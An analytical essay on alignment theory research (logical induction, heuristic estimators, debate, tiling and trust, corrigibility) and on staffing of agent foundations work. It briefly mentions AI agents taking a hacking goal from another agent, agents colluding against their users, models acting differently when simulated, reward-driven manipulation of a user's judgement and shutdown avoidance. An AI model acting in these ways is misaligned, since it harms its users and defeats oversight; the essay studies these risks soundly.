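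| Decision theory | Narrower question | Results about language models in repeated games |
| Self-modification and corrigibility | Mostly left alone | Reasons to expect trouble, but no remedy |
| What to align a system to | Left alone | A detector for outcomes to avoid |

### Logical uncertainty

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because in standard logic any statement implies a true one. In ordinary probability theory, a claim can't be less likely than a statement that implies it. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, so the theory can't describe the uncertainty of someone who hasn't calculated the digit yet.

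"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day the reasoner sets prices, a slow process proves a few more theorems, and traders buy and sell. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

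Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one fund, then searches for prices that limit how much the fund can gain from that day's trades, whatever turns out to be true. The limit starts at half a dollar and halves each day, so the fund never makes more than a dollar in total.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why many good habits of reasoning follow from having prices that efficient traders can't exploit. If the prices ignored a pattern that an efficient method could find, a trader could use that method to exploit them. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

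ARC's estimators come from a different proposal. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It returns a guess even with no arguments, and updates that guess when given a new argument.

Prime numbers show the difference between the two proposals. Two consecutive numbers near 10,000 are never both prime, because one of them is even. But a number of that size has about a 1 in 9.2 chance of being prime, so if we presume independence, we estimate about a 1 in 85 chance that both are. A heuristic estimator can keep this wrong estimate until someone gives it the argument about even numbers. A logical inductor that priced these claims at 1.2 cents each, with each paying $1 if true, would lose about $1.20 per hundred to a trader who sold them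 all, so it must eventually learn the pattern without being given the argument.

The estimate can be completely wrong. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many such pairs exist. Christiano and colleagues accept this, because their probabilities account for bad luck but not for the chance that someone will notice a new reason. A valid argument can also make an estimate worse, for instance by correcting one of two errors that had cancelled out. A safety estimate that reports zero risk may therefore mean only that nobody has found the relevant argument.

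Christiano and colleagues also list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as giving the same answer when someone repeats an argument. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own revisions. If it predicts that a second argument will raise its estimate from 80 to 90 on average, its estimate should already be 90. Garrabrant and colleagues had proved that logical inductors acquire a similar property over time.

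So logical induction has the stronger guarantees, but it takes too much computation to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call their algorithm impractical. It searches for prices by brute force, and there are more than 10^104 ways to price 100 claims to the nearest ten cents. No program can calculate how long to wait for a good answer, either. If one could, we could find out whether any given statement has a proof by waiting until the calculated day and checking whether its price was close enough to $1, and no program can settle that question for every statement.

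A developer needs an estimate before the release date. For wide random networks, ARC can produce one with a known amount of computation and compare it with sampling. To do this, ARC gave up the aim of assigning a sensible probability to every mathematical statement and worked instead on the average output of particular networks. This answers a narrower question than the original, and ARC is still looking for an answer for trained networks.

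Near-term theory has helped less with the related problem of a world too big to be among an agent's hypotheses. The work on belief-state geometry avoided this problem by using processes small enough for a network to track. Progress has come from foundational work. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Bayesian agents whose hypotheses can include worlds that contain the agents themselves. But the construction uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it, and that no ordinary program can fully implement.

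### Subsystem alignment

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair asks how to examine a machine learning system and tell whether it is, or contains, an optimiser or an agent. Evaluators could use an answer immediately. Developmental interpretability instead addresses when structure forms during training and how complex that structure is.

We can't infer from that which goal has formed. Suppose a network learns to head for red doors. If we swap red and green in every training image, swap the matching starting weights, and train again, the new network goes through the same stages, with the same learning coefficient at each, but learns to head for green doors. So we can't use the coefficient to distinguish the two goals, however accurately we measure it. In the mouse experiment too, researchers learned what each stage was for by watching where the mouse went.

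Susceptibilities do better because they connect the network to particular training examples. A researcher could check whether examples with red doors affect a network differently from examples with green ones, but would have to think of colour first. The method is therefore adequate for finding a known fault, such as a preference for long answers, but much less so for finding an aim that nobody suspects.

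Some goals don't come from training. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Another AI agent had given them the goal. Training may have made the agents willing to accept such a goal, and a good theory of training might explain how. But the goal itself came from their inputs, so studying how their weights formed could not have revealed it.

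Levine also points out that a friendly goal isn't enough. A drone whose goal is to deliver a pizza will set it down in traffic if its map marks a highway as the address. A full account of subsystem alignment would therefore have to cover a system's beliefs as well as its goals, and the work on belief states is at least a start on understanding the beliefs.

### Robust delegation

Debate reduces how much anyone has to trust a more capable successor, because the judge only has to decide whether a few narrow claims are true, not whether the system is trustworthy.

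*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) took a similar approach to agents that act on proofs. One agent can't easily give another general permission to act, because it would have to endorse in advance every judgement the other might make. If the second agent only thinks and the first does all the acting, the problem reduces to an easier one that the paper had already dealt with. The debate safety case has much the same arrangement, since the agent only writes a paper and people decide what to do with it.

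The debate theorems make the demanding assumption that the judge's answers to the narrowest claims are true. Errors in those answers can grow on the way up. In an argument with ρ = 4, the error rate can increase fourfold at each level, or by a factor of 1,024 over five levels. If people misjudge one in 10,000 of the narrowest claims, about 10% of the final answers could be wrong. Mistakes scattered at random would usually do less harm than this worst case, but a system rewarded for winning has an incentive to find the worst case.

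Debate ensures correct answers to stable questions if training goes well and the judge is very reliable on small questions. It doesn't ensure that a successor acting on its own for months is safe, and it helps an AI decide whether to trust the next AI only if somebody turns that decision into a question that can be debated before a competent judge.

### Decision theory for language models

Levine treats the prisoner's dilemma as a live problem for AI agents that can read each other's code. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, but it defects against a program that differs only by one extra space.

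FairBot is less strict, cooperating if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A formal system can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that they do cooperate. The same theorem led Demski and Garrabrant's agent to take five dollars instead of ten, but here it produces the better outcome.

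The result suits short programs better than language models. Nobody knows how to prove what a network with billions of weights will do in a negotiation, so FairBot would probably find no proof and defect. Levine mentions two alternatives. An agent could use something like logical induction to estimate the probability that the other agent cooperates before any proof exists, or it could run the other agent's code, occasionally acting without a simulation so that two such agents don't simulate each other forever. The second method seems more practical for networks, although a model that could recognise when it was being simulated might cooperate only then.

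Cooperation between AI systems isn't always good for people. Agents that understand each other completely could collude against the people they work for, in ways those people couldn't detect.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) starts from language models as they are. It treats a reasoning model as sampling from its beliefs, rather than maximising expected utility as classical theory assumes players do. If the model assigns a 70% chance to its opponent cooperating, then 70% of the time it might act as though cooperation were certain, and the other 30% as though defection were.

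The paper's results require two conditions. The model must update its beliefs about the other players consistently as it watches them, and it must eventually play almost as well as those beliefs allow, though it may play poorly for a long time first. The second condition applies only to situations that come up in play, so the model could be badly wrong about moves that nobody makes.

That restriction matters because agent foundations studies those moves, such as taking the other banknote. Work on repeated games can show that language models learn to cooperate, but it can do so without answering the questions about those moves. It is therefore useful to anyone deploying many agents, but it doesn't replace the original theory.

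### Self-modification, trust and corrigibility

Demski still works on the original question about successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust between two agents, or between one agent at two different times. The first trusts the second if it wouldn't prefer to modify the second, given the chance. In the paper's terms, a property "tiles" if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it, so the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

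The definition applies to an AI and its successor, and to people deciding whether to rely on an AI. It also describes part of corrigibility when the roles are reversed, because an AI that trusts people in this sense does not want to manipulate them or interfere when they switch it off.

Ordinary ways of making decisions often fail to tile. Suppose Omega, who predicts you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $45 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Yet once the coin has landed heads, an agent that considers only what it can still gain will refuse. Before the toss, that agent would have wanted to rewrite itself to pay. An agent that follows updateless decision theory does whatever it would have committed to in advance, so it pays and has no reason to rewrite itself.

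Demski and colleagues prove that, under various assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short if the agent chooses its entire policy at once. But no real agent could plan every future decision in one calculation, and an agent that did wouldn't need to trust its later self.

If the agent instead makes one decision at a time, it can end up with a worse outcome than it could have had. Suppose it presses a red or green button, forgets having done so, and then presses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other press to be red, red is the better choice, and it ends up with $5 instead of $10. An agent in this position would want to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to exclude such cases.

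Demski and colleagues' most realistic theorem doesn't require the agent to know its later choices, but relies on two other assumptions instead. Each self-modification can change only one future choice, and the agent must estimate the value of its best later action at least as highly as if it already knew what that action was. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe their results as sketches, and think such theorems are still far from offering much practical advice.

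Even a finished theorem of this kind wouldn't guarantee that an agent leaves itself unmodified, because an agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself might be indifferent and do it anyway. The theorems also hold for any goal, so a harmful agent that met the assumptions would have no reason to give up its harmful goal. Tiling can therefore preserve an existing safety property but can't add one.

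Demski (2026) explains in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* that the first paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class that always works as intended. A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. This seems closer to current AI agents, which can change their later behaviour just by saving a misleading note.

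Demski also has plans that connect the theory to existing models. *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, describes a speculative project to guess what advice a theory of trust would eventually give engineers, so that people could try it on systems like today's. Another MATS profile proposes to model human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as a second, then ask when one should trust the other. This poses the problem clearly, but it is impractical for all the same reasons as logical induction.

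Trust can break down even between selves that want the same thing. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* gives the example of Dean, who works late every night because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow if he went to bed early. Each of his selves makes a sensible choice given what it expects of the others, so the pattern lasts. The essay leaves applying this to language models for later.

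*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) is closer to machine learning. It studies agents that can change their own design, and finds that they are guaranteed to keep learning reliably from data only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the models they can turn themselves into. Capacity is roughly how wide a variety of patterns a model can fit. Without a limit, an agent could keep making changes that improve its score now and end up unable to learn a task it could once have learned. This is one of the more usable results about self-modification because a developer could try to enforce such a limit, although the limit would protect the agent's ability to learn and not its goals.

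Near-term theory has made less progress on corrigibility. The power-seeking theorems suggest that many goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown, but they don't provide a goal that wouldn't. ARC's estimators might one day estimate how often a model resists correction, and debate might help people judge whether it has resisted. Neither explains how to make a useful model that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed.

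### What to align a system to

Every method so far needs someone to specify what good behaviour is. ARC's plan requires a mathematically precise function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting state of the world. The function has to exist, even if it is far too slow to use in practice. Mike Winer, the ARC researcher who wrote the 2026 account of its agenda, considers this the most neglected part of the programme.

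Part of the reason is staffing. Winer thinks productive work on the question requires a strong grasp of ARC's methods and decent knowledge of the rest of alignment, and few people have both. He also expects it will be years before anyone can test an answer with ARC's tools.

No one has found a short set of rules that captures morality, so Winer looks at ways to defer the hard questions. One is corrigibility, in which the system leaves those questions to the user's future self. Another is indirect normativity, in which the system acts on its own guess about what an idealised future version of the user would want. Winer prefers a modest form of this, in which the AI would help users stay safe and learn about the world according to their present preferences, and would let their later selves decide the questions they can't yet answer. He contrasts this with grander schemes in which the AI consults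 an imaginary committee of the greatest minds.

Deferring to a future self creates a technical problem because the AI can influence that self's judgement. Suppose a user asks for help choosing a career, and the AI's reward depends on how satisfied the user is five years later. The AI could earn the reward by helping the user choose well, or by spending the five years persuading the user that a bad choice was a good one. Developers need what Winer calls decoupled feedback, which rewards the AI for making the world better, as the user eventually judges it, but not for influencing that judgement. Mechanistic anomaly detection might help to separate the two cases, if ARC could make it work.

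The catastrophe detector avoids some of this, because developers don't need a complete account of what is good to train a model not to cause disasters. They still have to decide what counts as a disaster, and the detector might never flag a gradual change that users come to approve of.

The other programmes don't answer the question. Singular learning theory relies on methods such as debate to answer it, and debate relies on the judge, so people have to provide the standard. They may well be the right ones to decide, but theorists still have to make sure that the system doesn't change the people who are judging it.

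### Questions that theorists might drop

One reply to all these gaps is that some questions don't need answers, because nobody will build the systems that raise them.

The reply works for an obstacle that early researchers on self-modification worked on. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove its own soundness, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't approve even a successor exactly as careful as it is.

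In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this, and their theorems about agents that maximise expected utility avoid the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates. Language models also act without a proof, so theorists can set this version of the problem aside and lose very little. It could return if a company allowed an AI to update itself only with a formal proof that the update was safe, but the company could foresee the difficulty and choose a different rule.

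The same reply fails for the broader question of how to trust a successor. In 2014 someone might reasonably have said that developers didn't have to build AI that helps design its own replacement. METR estimated that by November 2026, AI was doing enough of that work to speed up Anthropic's progress. Developers reached this point without building the self-rewriting agent of the early papers. They handed over one piece of the work after another because each handover was useful. People now have to decide how far to rely on research by systems that are shaping the next models.

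The proof-based obstacle came from one assumption about how an agent reasons, and developers avoided it by building agents that reason differently. The problem of trusting a successor remains when the design changes, because it arises whenever people want help from a system that is better at the work than they are. It would be safe to ignore only if every leading developer stopped using AI to build more capable AI.

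## What is lost when theorists change course

Few people know how to work on questions such as how an agent can trust its successor, and these questions will stay open unless someone keeps working on them. When theorists turn to current systems, the field may lose those people's skills. It may also stop choosing problems by how much they matter, and pursue a narrower range of research directions. Some of these losses are much easier to reverse than others.

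### People who know the subject

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated how many people worked full time at each technical AI safety organisation. Four of the organisations worked on agent foundations, but MIRI had closed its team of about ten in 2024. Dovetail had five people, CORAL two and Orthogonal one. These eight people were 1.3% of the total of about 604, and MIRI's closure had removed more than half of the agent foundations positions.

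These figures are rough guesses that McAleese based on staff pages and published work. They also leave out most independent researchers, including Wentworth and Lorell. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts people by topic and includes more of them. It names eight people under agent foundations and three who are trying to build a theory of agents from learning theory, and it estimates that one to ten people work on tiling. The lists are incomplete and overlap, but a total based on them would probably not exceed a few dozen people.

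Three former MIRI researchers, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, are working together again. They are in a group of five with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni, which Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. The group intends to work "in the spirit of" the old MIRI team, and its current projects are on concepts, trust between agents, and better foundations for game theory.

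The field was able to get part of the team back after about two years because these people had kept working on the subject. In 2024, several people inside and outside MIRI advised Demski to continue roughly the same research, and he opened a Patreon so that readers could pay for it directly. If he had retrained as an engineer, a grant in 2026 might not have brought him back.

Replacing a theorist who changes course is slow. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) describes learning natural abstraction from Wentworth as a full-time job. Duleba already had a deep background in computer science and software engineering, but still spent much more of the year studying than having new ideas. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth gives Duleba about a week of material. At that rate, an expert who taught one day a week could keep two or three newcomers busy. With no expert left, newcomers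 would have to work from old papers, which often leave out why people abandoned an idea.

This matters even to those who want to stop AI development rather than race to align it. When MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with the team, a reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause wouldn't sponsor research on the problems the pause was meant to give people time to solve. A pause would help much less if researchers spent its first few years relearning the subject.

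### Working where progress is easy

Wentworth thinks the field has already stopped choosing problems by importance. *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. Wentworth accuses the large majority of AI safety researchers of doing the same. He mostly assumes this is true, linking to other essays that argue for it, and tries to explain how it happened.

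His main explanation is selection. Alice and Bob are new to the field. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Bob's results are easy to see, but it is hard to measure whether they make human survival more likely.

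An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and each year funders renew 80% of those on the easy problem and 20% of those on the hard one. After two years, 32 people remain on the easy problem and two on the hard one. If funders then began renewing both groups at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 16 to 1 until new people arrived.

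Wentworth also thinks people flinch from hard problems. His third character, Carol, is working on latent knowledge when she realises that someone could tamper with the sensors, and wonders whether a solution could do without reliable sensors altogether. She can't see anywhere to start, so within seconds she goes back to an easier version, and she comes up with reasons for it afterwards. One reason on Wentworth's list is that the easier work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem, and this is close to Resolution's actual plan.

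The selection story is convincing as far as it goes, but as Wentworth concedes, selection would draw a crowd to easy problems whether or not they mattered. The crowd is therefore no evidence that Bob is wasting his time, and judging that requires looking at the work itself. Bob's subject has done better than the story suggests, since theorists have now found protocols that overcome the problem of obfuscated arguments for stable questions. Wentworth could fairly answer that these protocols set aside the hardest part by relying on the judge to be right about small questions.

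Several replies to the essay turned its charge against the theorists. One commenter, an outsider to the field, was half-tempted to call foundational work the real streetlight. The commenter argued, while admitting to overstatement, that mathematicians can always prove something about a toy model, and the result looks rigorous even if the model leaves out everything that matters about the systems people are building. Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc because, in his experience, physicists see footholds where others see a blank wall. The same commenter doubted this remedy, suggesting that physicists may get further because they can run experiments. In string theory, where they mostly can't, physicists still argue about whether the work is worth funding.

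Another commenter defended Wentworth's kind of research with an example from interpretability. If a researcher finds activity inside a model that correlates with deceiving people, the model might be planning to deceive, or it might only be thinking about someone else who does. To tell which, the researcher first needs an account of what deception is, and more measurements won't provide one. This seems to me a good reason for conceptual work, though such an account could be specific to neural networks.

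Asking what a researcher could do next if the easier problem were solved is more useful than asking how difficult it is. ARC's plan can't work without accurate estimates, so beating random sampling would remove a real obstacle, even though ARC's move to that problem from latent knowledge looks a lot like Carol's flinch. A better score on a sycophancy benchmark may not enable any particular next step. Funders could ask applicants this question, which makes the habit easier to restore than the skills, provided somebody still knows the hard problems well enough to judge the answers.

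### Too few bets

Resolution argues that most safety research inside AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Its founders could have joined a company and pursued their own approach there, but they decided against it partly because they thought it would be hard to avoid being drawn into urgent work on the systems that come before superintelligence.

Arb Research's review gives this some support. Although it lists 13 safety-related teams at Anthropic alone, from interpretability to model welfare, it estimates that more than 500 people across the industry work on what it calls iterative alignment. This means adjusting a model's outputs until they look right. The case for that work depends on several shared assumptions, such as that progress will be smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. If one of these is false,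 much of the work could fail together.

| Topic | Arb Research's estimate of full-time researchers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | More than 500 |
| Developmental interpretability and learning dynamics | 10–50 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | 1–10 |

Near-term theory was also small. Its three rows total between 16 and 70 people, so a theorist who left agent foundations for debate moved from one neglected subject to another. The field loses much more variety when a theorist joins a company's post-training team.

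Another example with invented numbers shows the value of variety. Suppose five programmes each have a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that developers keep using gradient training, and that each programme has an independent 20% chance of success if they do and no chance if they don't. Each programme still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 34%. A sixth programme of the same kind would raise that by about 3.3 percentage points. A programme that didn't depend on gradient training would add as much with only a 5% chance of success.

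Agent foundations is a natural candidate for that sixth place because its results don't assume any training method. But the example doesn't show that it should get the place. If its real chance of success is half a percent, another programme on neural networks is the better choice.

Funding for varied research can be restored quickly. Resolution's grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Experienced researchers are scarcer. Resolution says a shortage of people who could help found new teams is a bottleneck, and acknowledges that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. It also has no general plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring, though Gillen's group hopes to hire interns and junior researchers later.

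### The case that little is lost

Counting these as losses assumes that agent foundations was worth keeping. Its critics mainly object that researchers have no reliable way to tell whether they are on the right track. People reason badly through long abstract arguments when nothing outside the argument corrects them. A proof shows only that a theorem follows from its assumptions, so a theorist could spend a whole career proving theorems about a definition of "agent" that fits nothing anyone will build.

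Defenders of agent theory often compare it to the theory of computation, which Turing and others worked out before there were modern computers. One critic replies that this is a biased sample, because people forget the much larger amount of mathematics that never turned out to be useful. Computation may also be unusual in having such a clean theory. Plenty of intuitive ideas have never had one, and nobody knows yet whether agency will turn out to have one.

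The same critic found almost every attempt to explain agent foundations unsatisfying, and came to suspect that the problem was the subject rather than the writers. That is weaker evidence, since difficult subjects are often badly explained at first. But poor explanations still matter in practice. If outsiders can't follow the reasons for a line of research, they can't correct it, and funders can't tell a promising year from a wasted one.

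MIRI made this worse by keeping much of its research private. Demski left with the impression that secrecy had slowed the work considerably, because secret research lacks the feedback that public work gets. He also never quite knew what was supposed to happen if the team found something good enough.

Altair replies that critics mistake "no experiments" for "no contact with reality". While looking for conjectures, he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world closely enough. Once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he intends to work out concrete ways to apply it, including to current systems. After more than three years he doesn't have such a theory yet, and he wouldn't be surprised to need a few more years.

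In the meantime, theorists test conceptual work mainly against example cases. A definition that counts a bottle cap as an agent is probably wrong, and so is a decision rule that picks five dollars over ten. These tests have ruled out many attractive ideas, but they can't show that a definition that passes is useful.

Another defender pointed to Galileo's and Einstein's thought experiments and to information theory. Most conceptual work fails, but so do most experiments, and a few successes of this size may make up for all the failures. The critic answered that those ideas lasted because people later tested them. I think both are right, and that they disagree mainly about how long the test can wait. Theorists described the incentive to avoid shutdown years before anyone had a model to test for it. Those tests did eventually happen, but a theorist who expects superintelligence in three years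 can't count on having that much time.

MIRI's retreat from agent foundations is poor evidence for or against the approach. One commenter, whom MIRI had once supported, thought that many people took its admission of defeat to mean that the whole approach was hopeless. The commenter thought MIRI had made important progress but had paid too little attention to earlier research and was poorly organised. MIRI says agent foundations became its main focus only in 2013, and by 2017 it had moved on to engineering. Four years as one small organisation's first priority is a limited test of the approach.

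### Keeping a small group going

Gillen thinks the new team probably won't help if superintelligence comes soon. He says the same of most AI safety work, and considers delaying or stopping the race a higher priority. The team is continuing because the knowledge may be needed if there is more time.

A partial change of this kind keeps people who can teach the subject and notice when a near-term result bears on an old question, and such people are the scarcest resource. It would also need few staff, since five people would be 6% to 13% of the number Resolution hopes to have within two years. The arrangement could help the theorists too, since they joined partly to find out whether AI can speed up their research, though Gillen isn't sure how much it will.

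Sharing an organisation has risks that a separate group would avoid. Wentworth wants people who work on the hard problems to form a mostly separate community, because researchers tend to drift towards whatever their colleagues reward. Resolution worries that its own researchers will be pulled towards urgent work in the same way, so it plans to give each research director substantial freedom over topics and hiring. Gillen has made clear that joining doesn't mean endorsing everything else Resolution does.

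Resolution's structure can't protect the team from a decision about the whole organisation. Debate, singular learning theory and much of what remains of MIRI's programme now share an employer and, for the moment, a funder. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for research elsewhere. Spending some of it on agent foundations outside Resolution would reduce the chance that one closure again removes half the field.
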